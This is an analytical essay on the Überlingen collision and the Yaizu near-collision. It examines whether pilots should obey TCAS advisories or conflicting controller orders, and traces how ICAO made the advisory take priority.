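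The Boeing's crew had more consistent instructions. Their operator's manual required them to follow an advisory immediately and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They could disregard an advisory only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and it was absolutely clear that they did not need to change their flight path. Boeing's own training manual was milder, describing opposite manoeuvres as "not recommended", whereas the Tupolev manual prohibited them. The BFU found no obvious contradiction in the Boeing material, but noted that it left the decision to the pilot in command. The controller gave the captain no order that conflicted with the advisory, so he never had to choose between them.

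### German and Russian rules

Germany's official handbook for pilots, the Aeronautical Information Publication, stated that crews should follow all advisories unless they could see the other aircraft and decided that no change of path was necessary. It added that a pilot who chose not to follow an advisory should never manoeuvre the opposite way, because TCAS might be coordinating with another aircraft without the pilot's knowledge. The BFU found even this not clear enough, which seems harsh, since the FAA circular it praised allowed a similar exception for traffic in sight.

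The BFU's criticism of the German air traffic order is more convincing. The order referred to avoidance manoeuvres based on "recommendations" from on-board equipment. The BFU objects that a pilot could read this as a duty to follow the advisory despite the right-of-way rules, or as freedom to depart from both the advisory and the rules. It accepts that the pilot should in principle make the final decision, but argues that he has no better basis for it than TCAS.

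Under Annex 2 and German law, an aircraft gives way to one on its right, so the Boeing would have had to give way and the Tupolev to hold its heading and speed. Russia had published a different rule for two aircraft on collision courses at the same level, which required a pilot to descend if he saw the other aircraft on his left and to climb if he saw it on his right. The Boeing was on the Tupolev's left, so the Russian rule required the Tupolev to descend, as the controller had ordered and contrary to TCAS. The rule did not apply in German airspace, and nobody in the Tupolev's cockpit mentioned it in the final minute, so there is no evidence that it influenced the instructor. But an order to descend would not have seemed odd to a crew used to that rule.

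### Were the rules silent?

| Document | Decisive wording or content | Force for these crews | Answer to two opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2 | Act "as will best avert collision" | International Standard | None; the pilot judges |
| ICAO PANS-OPS | "Best judgement and full authority" | International procedure | None; the pilot may leave the controller's instruction |
| ICAO Annex 10 | Opposite manoeuvres "must be avoided" | Guidance | Do not descend against "climb" |
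| ICAO PANS-ATM | Controller stops changing the flight path | Procedure for controllers | Only after a pilot's report |
| ICAO training objectives, 1997 | Follow TCAS if orders conflict | Guidance | Follow the advisory |
| JAA Leaflet 11 | Same as the ICAO objective | None | Follow the advisory |
| FAA AC 120-55B | Respond immediately | None, but the basis of the Boeing crew's training | Follow the advisory, with two exceptions |
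| Tupolev manual | Controller ranked above TCAS; opposite manoeuvres prohibited | Airline instructions for the Tupolev's crew | Contradictory, but no descent against "climb" |
| Manufacturer's guide | "Backup", but pilots "must follow" | Training material | Follow the advisory over the current clearance |
| Boeing operator's manual | Never manoeuvre the opposite way | Airline instructions for the Boeing's crew | Follow the advisory unless the traffic is in sight and clearly no threat |
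| German pilots' handbook | Crews "should" follow advisories | Official information for German airspace | Follow the advisory, or at least do not oppose it |
| Russian right-of-way rule | Traffic on the left: descend | None over Germany | None |

Albright's claim holds for Annex 2 and PANS-OPS, the ICAO texts that dealt most directly with what pilots should do. Neither ranked an advisory above a controller's order, though ICAO's later rules did. The claim does not hold for ICAO's 1997 objectives, which included a direct answer. Several texts, including the Tupolev's manual, also prohibited descending against a "climb" advisory, whoever ordered the descent. The BFU's analysis similarly found no clear directive on contradictory orders, but a clear prohibition on manoeuvring against an advisory.

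The stronger complaint is that the guidance was scattered and inconsistent. A pilot could find the prohibition in one paragraph and a reason to disregard it in another. Bahrain, Russia and Switzerland submitted dissenting statements, which the BFU printed in its appendices, but none of the states involved publicly contested this part of the findings. Russia accepted that the descent had contradicted the advisory and did not argue that the rules had allowed it. It defended the crew mainly by pointing to what the controller had told them.

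## The Japan Airlines near-collision of January 2001

Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft passed about 135 metres apart near Yaizu, on the coast south-west of Tokyo. Both were descending, one because its crew followed a controller's order despite a "climb" advisory, and the other because its crew followed a "descend" advisory. Of the 677 people on board the two aircraft, 100 were injured. Both crews flew for the same airline, so a difference between Russian and Western training cannot explain the near-collision.

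The fullest account is the report that Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission adopted on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

### A forgotten aircraft

Flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard, took off from Tokyo's Haneda airport at 15:36 local time on 31 January 2001, bound for Naha on Okinawa. Ten minutes later a controller at the Tokyo centre cleared it to climb to FL 390. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 aboard, was flying east from Pusan in South Korea to Narita, Tokyo's other international airport. When its crew called the same controller at 15:48:14, the DC-10 was level at FL 370, which the 747 would have to climb through.

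The controller was a trainee, who rated his own proficiency at about four out of ten, and a supervisor was watching over him. Just before the DC-10's crew called, he had been trying to reach an American Airlines flight that was occupying the 747's planned level. He acknowledged the DC-10 and turned to other traffic. When the work eased, the supervisor used the lull to discuss how he had handled it, and both of them forgot the DC-10. (Japanese courts later convicted them both.)

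The centre's conflict alert should have warned the controllers three minutes before the aircraft lost separation. But the computer projected each track in a straight line, and the 747 was making a left turn near Yaizu. The alert came two and a half minutes late, at 15:54:15, 56 seconds before the aircraft were closest.

### The wrong flight number

The trainee decided to send the DC-10 down, but at 15:54:27 he told "Japan Air 907", the 747, to descend to FL 350 because of traffic. The 747's crew read the order back with their own call sign, but neither controller noticed the mistake. The supervisor heard something like an alarm behind the pilot's voice. The sound was TCAS, and the centre's recording of the reply includes the words "climb, climb, climb".

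The 747's captain had disconnected the autopilot as the order ended, and the nose began to drop at 15:54:34. TCAS issued "descend" in the DC-10 that same second and "climb" in the 747 a second later. Momentum carried the 747 up to about 37,200 feet, and both aircraft began to descend at 15:54:43.

After that, none of the controllers' instructions had any effect. The trainee believed he had told the DC-10 to descend. When it stayed level, he twice told its crew to turn right, at 15:54:38 and 15:54:49. They later said they had heard neither call. They were busy with the advisory, and TCAS was sounding "increase descent" during the second call. The supervisor then took over the radio and ordered "Japan Air 957" to descend, but no such flight was in the area. At 15:55:02 she told the 747 to climb to FL 390. This agreed with its advisory, but the crew did not respond.

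From 15:54:51 to 15:55:06, the recorded heights of the two aircraft stayed within about 100 feet of each other. TCAS did not reverse either advisory, and encounters like this one later prompted a change to its software.

### Why the 747's captain kept descending

The captain gave the investigators several reasons for his decision. He assumed that the controller could see all the traffic and had chosen a descent with the DC-10 in mind. He could see the DC-10 himself and believed his own aircraft was the lower of the two. He also doubted that the 747 could climb safely, because he had already reduced thrust, the engines would take time to recover, and pulling up in thin air might cause a stall.

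The commission tested the worries about the 747's performance in a flight simulator and found that the plane could have climbed. At that height, engines at idle needed about 20 seconds to recover full climb thrust, but the 747's engines had not yet slowed to idle and would have needed about 10 seconds.

The 747 could also have climbed by giving up speed. If the engines only balance drag, the height gained is the fall in the square of the speed, divided by twice the acceleration due to gravity. In the commission's example, slowing from 253 to 236 metres a second gives 424 metres, or 1,390 feet. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the example starts from an indicated airspeed of 290 knots and the 747 was flying at about 280. Starting from 280 knots gives roughly 900 feet, still well above the 300 to 500 feet that an advisory typically requires. In the simulated flight that followed the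 TCAS advisory, the 747 was at about 37,800 feet at the time of closest approach, some 2,000 feet above the DC-10's actual height.

The captain could not have known these results. Japan Airlines had not taught its pilots how the aircraft would perform in such a climb, and he had never had to recover climb thrust from idle at high altitude. He had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, but never with a controller ordering the opposite. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen had the same gap in their training.

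A video seminar in 1998 had covered the danger of flying against an advisory and the coordination between TCAS units. The commission thought a single seminar was not enough to make pilots remember this. The airline's operations manual required pilots to comply with an advisory unless the captain considered it unsafe, but did not explain what would count as unsafe. The warning that manoeuvring against an advisory could cancel out the other crew's response was in the 747's flight manual, but not in the manuals its pilots routinely used.

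It is uncertain whether anyone challenged the captain. A pilot in training sat in the right-hand seat, and the first officer sat behind the captain, where he could not easily see the TCAS display. Late in the investigation, the first officer said he had warned, "Captain, the DC-10 is descending!" The captain did not recall hearing it. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes, and the aircraft landed 49 minutes after the encounter, so the recording did not cover it. The commission thought the first officer had probably given the warning, but objected that it did not tell the captain to climb. The Tupolev's copilot was more explicit at Überlingen, but he also failed to stop the descent.

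### How the two aircraft missed

About six seconds before the aircraft were closest, the 747's captain realised from the DC-10's fixed position in his window that they were on a collision course, and he pushed the nose further down. At almost the same moment, the DC-10's pilots saw the top of the 747's fuselage, realised that it was diving, and pulled up together. Their advisory was still to descend at 2,500 feet a minute, and they had followed it for half a minute, but the commission judged that pulling up was appropriate in the circumstances.

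The DC-10 passed above the 747 at 15:55:11. The investigators estimated from radar and TCAS data that the closest distance was 135 metres, give or take 30, and the height difference 130 feet, give or take 70. All the injuries were aboard the 747, where the captain's last push threw people and serving trolleys upwards before they fell. Nine people were seriously injured. One trolley broke through the ceiling and stayed there until the aircraft landed.

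Daylight contributed to the danger. Each crew had seen the other's contrail from far away, and the commission thought the 747's captain may have been relying on avoiding the DC-10 by eye at the last moment. It considers avoiding another aircraft by eye practically impossible at such heights and speeds until the two are very close. When the captain pushed the nose down, the DC-10 was slightly below him, so he dived through its level.

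But daylight also allowed the DC-10's pilots to see which way the 747 was pointing while they still had a few seconds to act. At Überlingen, where the crews saw only lights, the last manoeuvres came too late. The Japanese aircraft were closing slightly faster than those at Überlingen, so a slower approach does not explain the different outcome. Luck probably explains part of it, since both Japanese crews' last manoeuvres were vertical but most of the final gap was horizontal, at between 100 and 160 metres.

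### Yaizu and Überlingen compared

| | Yaizu, 2001 | Überlingen, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller begins order to descend | 44 seconds before closest approach | 43 seconds before impact |
| TCAS issues "climb" to the crew with that order | 36 seconds before | 36 seconds before |
| Crew that followed the controller | 747 | Tupolev |
| Crew that followed TCAS | DC-10 | Boeing |
| Controllers | Trainee and supervisor, with a coordinator nearby | One man covering two workstations |
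| Controller's main error | Late, and addressed the wrong flight | Late |
| Visual conflict alert | Two and a half minutes late | Unavailable |
| First radio report of an advisory | 10 seconds after the aircraft passed | 13 seconds before impact, but the controller missed it |
| Closing speed | About 790 knots | About 710 knots |
| Conditions | Daylight, good visibility | Night, good visibility |
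| Last manoeuvres | 747 down, DC-10 up, about 6 seconds before | Boeing down, Tupolev up, in the last 2 seconds |
| Outcome | 100 people injured | 71 people killed |

The similar timing suggests that the Tupolev's crew were not unusual. In both cases, the crew had already begun to obey the controller's order when TCAS contradicted it, with about half a minute left. The commission thought it psychologically difficult for the 747's captain to change an action he had already started. He also trusted the controller's view of the traffic, as the Tupolev's instructor apparently did. The 747's captain made the same choice as the instructor despite having the simulator practice that the instructor lacked, so ordinary practice evidently does not guarantee that a pilot will follow TCAS.

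The controllers' errors were less alike. If the Tokyo trainee had used the right flight number, his order would have matched the DC-10's advisory. The Zurich controller addressed the aircraft he meant to, but his order still contradicted TCAS. The commission had foreseen that even a correctly addressed order could conflict with an advisory, because the Tokyo controllers' radar information was 2 to 13 seconds old and nothing coordinated their instructions with TCAS.

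It also suggested that an earlier radio call from the DC-10 might have helped. The company's manuals allowed the DC-10's crew to wait until the danger was over before reporting the advisory. If they had reported it as they began to descend, the 747's crew, on the same frequency, might have realised that both aircraft were descending. Überlingen gives some reason to doubt this, because nobody in the Tupolev reacted to the Boeing's "TCAS descent" call, though an earlier call might have had more effect.

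### What Japan recommended, and when

Accounts of Überlingen differ on whether ICAO had ignored a warning from Japan or was still considering it. The sequence of events was as follows:

- **22 June 2001:** The Japanese investigators published an interim report with three proposals to Japan's transport minister.
- **14 September 2001:** Japan Airlines instructed its pilots to comply with advisories immediately, and warned that opposite manoeuvres could greatly reduce separation.
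- **14 December 2001:** The investigators published a draft of their factual findings, and held a public hearing on it the next month.
- **1 July 2002:** The Tupolev and the Boeing collided over Überlingen.
- **12 July 2002:** The investigators adopted their final report, with recommendations to ICAO.
- **30 August 2002:** ICAO wrote to its member states about the Japanese report and asked them to check airlines' manuals.

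The June 2001 proposals were to improve communication between controllers and crews, to train them accordingly, and to study how pilots responded to TCAS advisories. They did not specify whether a controller's instruction or an advisory should take priority. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), the investigators had concluded that mixed-up communications and manoeuvring against TCAS caused the near-collision. In their letter to the minister, the investigators were more cautious and left the causes to the final report, but they did state that the 747 had descended on the controller's instruction, against its advisory, while the other aircraft descended in accordance with its own advisory.

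The final report was much more direct. The commission believed that ICAO's rules had influenced what both crews did, and asked ICAO to make three changes:

- State explicitly, in Annex 6 (on aircraft operation) or PANS-OPS, that pilots should always comply with an advisory except in a few limited circumstances, and in particular when a controller's order conflicts with it.
- Describe in PANS-OPS the danger of manoeuvring against an advisory.
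- Require pilots to report an advisory before the conflict is over, unless the manoeuvre makes this too difficult.

It also told the Japanese minister that any exceptions, including cases in which a pilot should follow the controller instead, needed to be concrete and clear.

The only proposals the commission lists from before Überlingen are those of June 2001, which went to the minister. The dates do not support the claim that ICAO had ignored a Japanese recommendation before the collision, or was still processing one. ICAO responded to the final report within seven weeks but did not amend its rules until November 2003.

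On 1 July 2002, PANS-OPS still let pilots choose between following TCAS and following the controller. ICAO could have changed this without waiting for Japan, since its 1997 training objectives already called for pilots to follow TCAS. The Japanese investigators could also have written to ICAO sooner. They had established by June 2001 that both crews had descended, one following the controller and the other following TCAS, and within three months Japan Airlines had told its own pilots to follow TCAS.

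## The view that the advisory must prevail

An American pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, asked for binding advisories almost ten years before Überlingen. On 8 October 1992 its representative told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, which was reviewing the first months of TCAS in service, that the system should work like the ground proximity warning, which crews trust completely and answer "in a mandatory sense". The FAA's case study quotes this testimony and notes that the official documents of the time did not match it. In a 1985 circular, for example, ICAO had described such devices as a "back-up" to established rules and air traffic services.

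The BFU made the same comparison in 2004, classing TCAS with the stall warning and the ground proximity warning as devices meant to break a chain of errors already leading to an accident. On this view, a crew should not weigh an advisory against the controller's order, because the advisory suspends that order while it is active. The BFU writes that, since the advisory takes priority, "there is no contradiction" between the advisory and the order.

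### The case for priority

A crew that receives a TCAS advisory cannot tell whether other safeguards, such as separation by a controller, are working, and has no time to find out. This is enough to support the BFU's argument that the advisory must prevail. The BFU starts from a stronger claim, that TCAS issues an advisory only when the other safeguards have proved inadequate or wrong. That claim is too strong, because TCAS projects the gap between two aircraft and has no information on whether a controller has just given an order that would widen it. In its 1997 training objectives, ICAO told pilots to expect advisories when aircraft used parallel runways less than 1,200 feet apart, even if nothing had gone wrong.

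Crews have little time to act on an advisory. At cruising height, it comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest. If the crew react after five seconds, accelerate vertically at the expected quarter of a g and then hold a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute, they will have moved about 700 feet by the closest point. Each further second of delay reduces that by 25 feet. Ten seconds spent consulting the controller would therefore lose 250 feet, when an advisory typically calls for a change of only 300 to 500. Consulting the controller may also take longer than ten seconds. At Überlingen, 18 seconds passed between the start of the controller's first order and the instructor's reply.

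The controller would also have answered from older information. TCAS recalculated the time to closest approach every second, while the Zurich radar display updated every 12 seconds. Between updates, the aircraft came about 2.4 nautical miles closer together. The Boeing also descended about 500 feet between the updates at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24. The BFU later recommended that Skyguide's radar update at least every 8 seconds, which would still be far slower than TCAS. The article *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* adds that a controller who has seen the danger must still assess it, find a solution and transmit it, often while dealing with other aircraft.

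TCAS updates its data frequently, but the data can still be inaccurate. The units at Überlingen calculated vertical speed from heights reported in steps of 25 feet, so their figures lagged behind the aircraft's real movements. ICAO's training objectives also warned of short-term errors when the other aircraft accelerates sharply up or down. But pilots cannot detect such errors in the seconds available, so the errors give them little reason to prefer another source.

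The crew are also the only people who receive both orders, because the controller learns of an advisory only if they report it. A rule for resolving the conflict therefore has to be a rule for pilots. A data link that showed advisories on the controller's screen would weaken this part of the argument, and the BFU recommended in 2004 that ICAO start developing one.

Even with such a link, the need to coordinate the two aircraft would remain a reason to give the advisory priority. The controller gave an order only to the Tupolev and assumed that the Boeing would hold its level, whereas the TCAS advisories were meant to move both aircraft. Either plan could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's captain followed TCAS. Crews therefore most need a single source that both will obey. The controller cannot reliably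 be that source, because he may have given an order to only one crew, as at Überlingen, or to neither.

The argument that the advisory must prevail supports a general rule better than it supports any single act of obedience. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and died because the other crew did not follow theirs. The BFU writes that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it and comply. A crew has more reason to obey when it is confident that the other crew will too, and a rule that lets pilots choose reduces that confidence.

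A later incident had the same pattern, but with both aircraft climbing. Learmount, writing for the aviation news service FlightGlobal, describes a EUROCONTROL case in which a Boeing 767's crew disregarded a "descend" advisory and climbed on a controller's instruction, while the pilot of an Airbus A319 was following a "climb" advisory. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

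The BFU accepts in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but argues that he has "no better basis" for it than TCAS. The evidence from the Tupolev supports this. Besides the advisory, the instructor had only a traffic display too imprecise to steer by, lights in the dark, and a controller who gave him the wrong direction and an outdated level for the Boeing. But the claim does not hold for every encounter. Near Yaizu, the DC-10's pilots had good reason to pull up against their advisory once they saw the 747 diving.

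### How priority became the rule

In its letter of 30 August 2002, ICAO announced that its Air Navigation Commission, which prepares its technical standards, would review the TCAS provisions at a session starting on 7 October. The BFU issued safety recommendation 18/2002 on 1 October, before the session began.

The BFU asked ICAO to change Annex 2, Annex 6 and PANS-OPS so that pilots would have to follow advisories whether a contrary instruction came "prior to, during, or after" them. They would have to keep following the advisory until TCAS indicated the conflict was over, unless the situation made this too dangerous. The words "prior to" covered the Tupolev's case, since they would require a crew to reverse a manoeuvre already begun on a controller's order.

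According to the FAA, EUROCONTROL had already warned pilots in July 2002, and the British aviation authority had done so in August. On 26 September EUROCONTROL also set up a high-level group on air traffic safety, whose priorities included clearer TCAS rules.

The commission proposed amendments to two of the three documents that the BFU had named. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper for an air navigation conference, records wide support among member states. The ICAO Council adopted the change to Annex 6 on 13 March 2003, and it took effect on 27 November 2003. The change required operators' manuals to include policy, instructions, procedures and training requirements for avoiding collisions and using TCAS. It referred readers to PANS-OPS for the procedures. The FAA gives the same two dates for the PANS-OPS amendment, which contained the rule of priority.

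The new PANS-OPS chapter, which ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* reproduces, gave pilots these duties when an advisory comes:

- Respond immediately by following it, unless this would endanger the aircraft.
- Follow it "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre.
- Do not manoeuvre in the opposite direction.
- Tell the controller as soon as workload permits, including the direction of any deviation.
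- Comply promptly with any later change to the advisory.
- Change the flight path no more than the advisory requires.
- Return promptly to the controller's instruction or clearance when the conflict is over, and report doing so.

The second duty was clearer than the manufacturer's guide. The guide had given advisories priority over the current clearance, whereas ICAO now referred to an instruction to manoeuvre, such as the order to descend to FL 350.

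ICAO left some ambiguity. The new chapter kept the clause on the pilot's "best judgement and full authority", to which the BFU objected. It also explained only in a note that failing to manoeuvre could be as dangerous as manoeuvring the wrong way. A crew already descending when "climb" sounds can break the rule by continuing to descend. In May 2004 the BFU issued another recommendation, 06/2004, asking ICAO to make its texts uniform and to forbid pilots to "maintain a vertical rate" opposite to an advisory.

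What happened to the Annex 2 proposal is less clear. FlightGlobal reported that ICAO had sent its members a proposal to clarify that annex, and that the commission would consider their replies in March. ICAO's conference paper, dated 29 April 2003, lists the changes to Annex 6 and PANS-OPS but none to Annex 2. The BFU was still asking for consistency in Annex 2 a year later. *SERA.3201 General*, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), shows that the old sentence about acting "as will best avert collision" also survives in European law. The rule of priority thus entered ICAO's procedures, which rank below its Standards, while the Standard in Annex 6 required airlines to cover the subject in their manuals.

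The BFU's recommendation 18/2002 supported a change that was already under way, so the BFU does not deserve all the credit for the amendments. ICAO's August letter had already stressed the same priority, and ICAO named the Japanese report on Yaizu as the reason for its review without mentioning the BFU's recommendation. The recommendation's wording, however, dealt more explicitly with the order in which the two commands might arrive.

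### The rule in 2026

ICAO's procedures still give an active advisory precedence over a controller's instructions. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) translates these procedures into formulas that a computer can check against radio calls and flight data. One formula requires an aircraft with a "climb" advisory to be climbing within five seconds. Another forbids it to descend during the response period, unless TCAS reverses the advisory.

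A program replaying the Überlingen data flagged the Tupolev for breaking both rules at 21:35:01, 31 seconds before the collision. It also flagged the crew's failure to report the advisory. The replay shows that the instructor's problem has a definite answer under the present rule, and early enough to matter. It doesn't show what he should have understood in 2002, because the crew had worked under vaguer rules.

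The European Union put the rule into its common rules of the air, which bind pilots directly. Britain kept the same text, and the wording of the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* is almost identical to ICAO's. Pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. The ban on opposite manoeuvres and the duties to report and to return to the clearance also follow ICAO's list. Crews must normally fly with TCAS set to issue resolution advisories, and may limit it to traffic advisories only in certain cases, such as when an abnormal procedure calls for it.

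The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a bulletin because some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory when they thought they could see the other aircraft. The agency said the rule applies in every class of airspace and in all weather. The new material in its consolidated edition of the regulation, *Easy Access Rules for Standardised European Rules of the Air (SERA)* (August 2025), mainly concerns aircraft that take off vertically.

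In the United States, the FAA sets out the same priority in guidance. In June 2008 it sent operators a notice titled "Fly the RA", which opened with the example of Überlingen and repeated the principle of always following an advisory. In its case study, the FAA calls for every aircraft involved to comply immediately, even when a controller orders something else. It also recommends that airlines stress the principle at every stage of pilot training and replay the Überlingen scenario in simulators. Neither the captain of the Boeing at Überlingen nor the captain of the 747 at Yaizu had practised a similar scenario.

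Pilots must obey the controller until they receive a resolution advisory, which then takes priority. EUROCONTROL's ACAS Bulletin 22 describes crews who ignored a controller's heading or vertical speed instructions after only a traffic advisory, or after seeing another aircraft on their display. The Tupolev's crew were therefore right to start descending when the controller told them to, but today's rule would have required them to climb instead about two seconds later.

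### What the controller must do

The controller's role changes in stages, which EUROCONTROL explained to pilots and controllers in *Interaction ATC and Pilots during an ACAS event* (ACAS Safety Letter, 2002). The BFU quotes the PANS-ATM text on which they are based.

| Stage | Crew | Controller | Is the controller responsible for separation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory | Prepare, but do not manoeuvre because of it | Continues to give instructions | Yes |
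| Resolution advisory | Follow it and report it as soon as possible | After the report, acknowledges it, stops trying to change the flight path and gives traffic information | Not for that aircraft and others directly affected, once it has left its clearance |
| Conflict over | Return to the clearance and report this | Acknowledges the report, and may issue a different clearance | Yes, once the handover back is complete |

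If the crew report that they have resumed their clearance, the controller becomes responsible again when he acknowledges the report. If they report that they are still returning to it, he may give them a different clearance, and he becomes responsible again when they acknowledge the new one. *Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a British military regulation, also makes the controller's acknowledgement a condition of his becoming responsible again, and requires controllers to stop giving instructions that contradict an advisory once they know of it.

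Under these rules, responsibility passes from the controller when the aircraft leaves its clearance, but he has to stop giving instructions only when he hears the crew's report. In between, he may keep trying to separate two aircraft for which he is formally no longer responsible. At Überlingen this interval never ended, because the controller missed the Boeing crew's report. Giving advisories priority made the interval less dangerous, because a crew that receives a contrary order during it must now disregard the order. It did not remove the interval, since PANS-ATM already contained both provisions in 2002.

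Luvini and colleagues gave their program a stricter rule that forbids most contrary orders from the moment an advisory becomes active. Controllers could obey it only if they learned of the advisory immediately.

### A third aircraft

A controller may have a reason for his order that the crew cannot see. He may send an aircraft down because another is just above it, and a crew that climbs on a TCAS advisory instead could avoid one collision but cause another. His order may also be based on some other hazard that TCAS does not detect.

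Defenders of the rule can reply that the controller has usually not compared the two dangers. He may know about the third aircraft, but he generally does not know that TCAS has issued a climb advisory to the crew and a descend advisory to another. An order that was sensible before the advisories may become dangerous because of them. If he learns of the advisory, he can still give the crew traffic information about the third aircraft without ordering a manoeuvre.

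TCAS can also account for more than two aircraft. Sõnaveeb's *RA*, an entry in an Estonian dictionary portal, defines a resolution advisory as a recommendation for a manoeuvre to provide separation "from all threats", or for a restriction to maintain existing separation. If the climb brings a third aircraft into conflict, TCAS can change the advisory, and the crew must follow the change. A separate terrain warning takes precedence over TCAS.

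Following an advisory normally changes an aircraft's altitude by only 300 to 500 feet, which leaves at least 500 feet between it and a third aircraft cruising steadily at the next level, 1,000 feet away. This margin is less reliable if one crew disobeys its advisory. At Überlingen, where one crew did, both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet, enough to pass through the next level.

The objection still has some force when the third aircraft has no working transponder, because TCAS cannot detect it but a controller might know about it from another source. TCAS also cannot issue an advisory against an aircraft that does not report its height. Giving the advisory priority in these cases depends on a judgement of probability. A crew with an advisory already has one aircraft projected to pass dangerously close within about half a minute, and an undetected third aircraft within a few hundred feet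 is much less likely at cruising levels.

The BFU found no other aircraft in that part of the airspace over Lake Constance, and there is no sign that the controller was protecting the Tupolev from anything above it. He had an ordinary reason to choose a descent, because his paper strip already showed FL 350 as the Tupolev's level for a later part of its route.

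## The view that a person must keep the final decision

After the collision, FlightGlobal published a letter by Frank W. Fischer, president of the International Advisory Group Air Navigation Services in Germany, defending airlines that put the controller first. Fischer wrote that a controller has to have complete information on all the traffic in a sector, whereas a pilot can have only "part-knowledge" of it. He also argued that TCAS was developed for regions without air traffic control and for times when control breaks down, as in a radio failure. By this reasoning, nobody should blame the Tupolev's pilots for obeying a controller with whom they seemed to be in good contact.

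ICAO gave the final decision to the pilot in command, not the controller. In its letter of August 2002, it described TCAS as assisting that pilot in "choosing the best course of action to avoid a collision". The two versions of the view would lead to different actions if a captain distrusted the controller, but at Überlingen they led to the same one because the pilot in command chose to trust him.

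ICAO's letter on the pilot's responsibility also asked states to stress following the advisory even against a controller's order, so ICAO did not treat that responsibility as freedom to pick either order. FlightGlobal read the clause on "full authority" more literally and concluded that pilots could ignore any standard procedures they were given.

Fischer also claimed that ICAO's rules gave precedence to the controller, but the sentence he quoted from PANS-ATM was only an instruction to controllers to treat aircraft with and without TCAS alike, not a rule about whom pilots should obey. TCAS was also meant for places with air traffic control, and the BFU describes it as a last defence "even in the presence of full ATC services". Fischer's argument about information is more serious, but it concerns controllers in general. He did not defend the Zurich controller's handling of the traffic, and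 held air traffic control wholly to blame for the accident.

### The dissenting statements

Russia, Bahrain and Switzerland disagreed with parts of the BFU's report, and the BFU printed their statements without comment in the appendices. The United States sent only editorial corrections.

Russia came closest to defending the instructor's choice. It accepted that the descent had contradicted the advisory, but argued that the crew had been "unable to follow" it because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above at FL 360. Russia added that the wrong bearing and the contradictory orders had not helped the crew decide correctly.

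The timing weakens this defence. TCAS issued its "climb" advisory when the Tupolev was at about 36,000 feet, and the aircraft passed 35,500 feet nearly 20 seconds later. The controller's report of traffic at FL 360 also came well after the advisory. Russia's explanation may explain why the crew kept descending, since by then a climb would have seemed to lead towards the other aircraft, but it cannot explain their original decision not to climb.

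Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew "had a real possibility to avoid collision", because they had heard three orders for the Tupolev to descend and the Tupolev crew's reply. The recordings contain two such orders, followed by a traffic report. Fischer asked why the Boeing's crew had not stopped descending. Both implied that the crew should have set aside an advisory because of radio calls they might have heard.

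Switzerland wanted the BFU to add a third immediate cause, that the Tupolev was still descending at about 1,900 feet a minute when it reached FL 350, the level the controller had assigned, and continued below it. On this account, the crew disobeyed TCAS and did not fully obey the controller either. Switzerland also wanted the findings to state that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

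Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted the BFU to base its analysis solely on the work of its human factors group. It thought the findings could make individuals seem at fault when "the environment in which they were placed conspired against them". It mostly criticised Skyguide's management, which it said should have assessed the risks of that night's work and could have insisted on two controllers. It also criticised the Tupolev crew's teamwork before the traffic advisory, when they had enough information to recognise a conflict.

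Each state thus directed attention away from its own crew or controller. None asked the BFU to find that the controller's order should have taken priority.

In *Controller/Pilot Interaction in Solving the Problem of Conflict Resolution* (2003), a paper for an ICAO conference, Russia warned that contradictory orders could recur because radar separation minima, especially near airports, were close to the distances at which TCAS acts. It added that a spurious advisory could send a crew into a conflict where none had existed. Russia did not ask ICAO to leave the final decision to a person. It wanted ICAO to define the role of each safety system, and expected future systems using artificial intelligence to make avoiding manoeuvres automatically.

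The Interstate Aviation Committee, an intergovernmental body based in Moscow, made more specific proposals in *On the Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2003). It wanted advisories to be sent to controllers automatically and a mechanism to rule out incompatible commands. It also wanted pilot training to follow ICAO's August 2002 letter, and so accepted guidance that gave the advisory priority over the controller's instruction.

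### Pilots' and controllers' associations

Pilots and controllers had the most authority to lose, but their international associations did not defend it in this case. In August 2002, a month after the collision, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) issued a safety bulletin urging pilots to follow advisories. IFALPA's *Follow the TCAS RA?* (2021) gave the same advice, even for pilots who believe they can see the other aircraft. It said that situations in which following an advisory would endanger the aircraft are "extremely rare".

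The pilots' federation, IFALPA, and the controllers' federation, IFATCA, issued a joint statement, *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (2020). It tells pilots always to follow a TCAS resolution advisory, and tells controllers to stop giving instructions once a pilot has reported one.

IFALPA left the pilot a final decision when an autopilot flies the advisory. Its *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014) accepts such systems if they warn the pilot before changing the flight path and if the pilot can disconnect the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre and fly the advisory by hand.

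### Responsibility, information and habit

One argument for this view is that a captain is responsible for everyone aboard, which a device cannot be. A rule that makes the captain follow the device but still holds him responsible for the result gives him responsibility without control. The FAA's current guidance, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), keeps the two together by stating that TCAS does not reduce a crew's responsibility or authority.

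But being responsible does not give a captain better information. The Tupolev's instructor had full authority but did not know that the Boeing was descending. He was also responsible only for his own aircraft, although his choice determined whether the Boeing crew's manoeuvre would work. He could accept a risk on behalf of the 69 people aboard the Tupolev, but he could not consult the two men in the Boeing.

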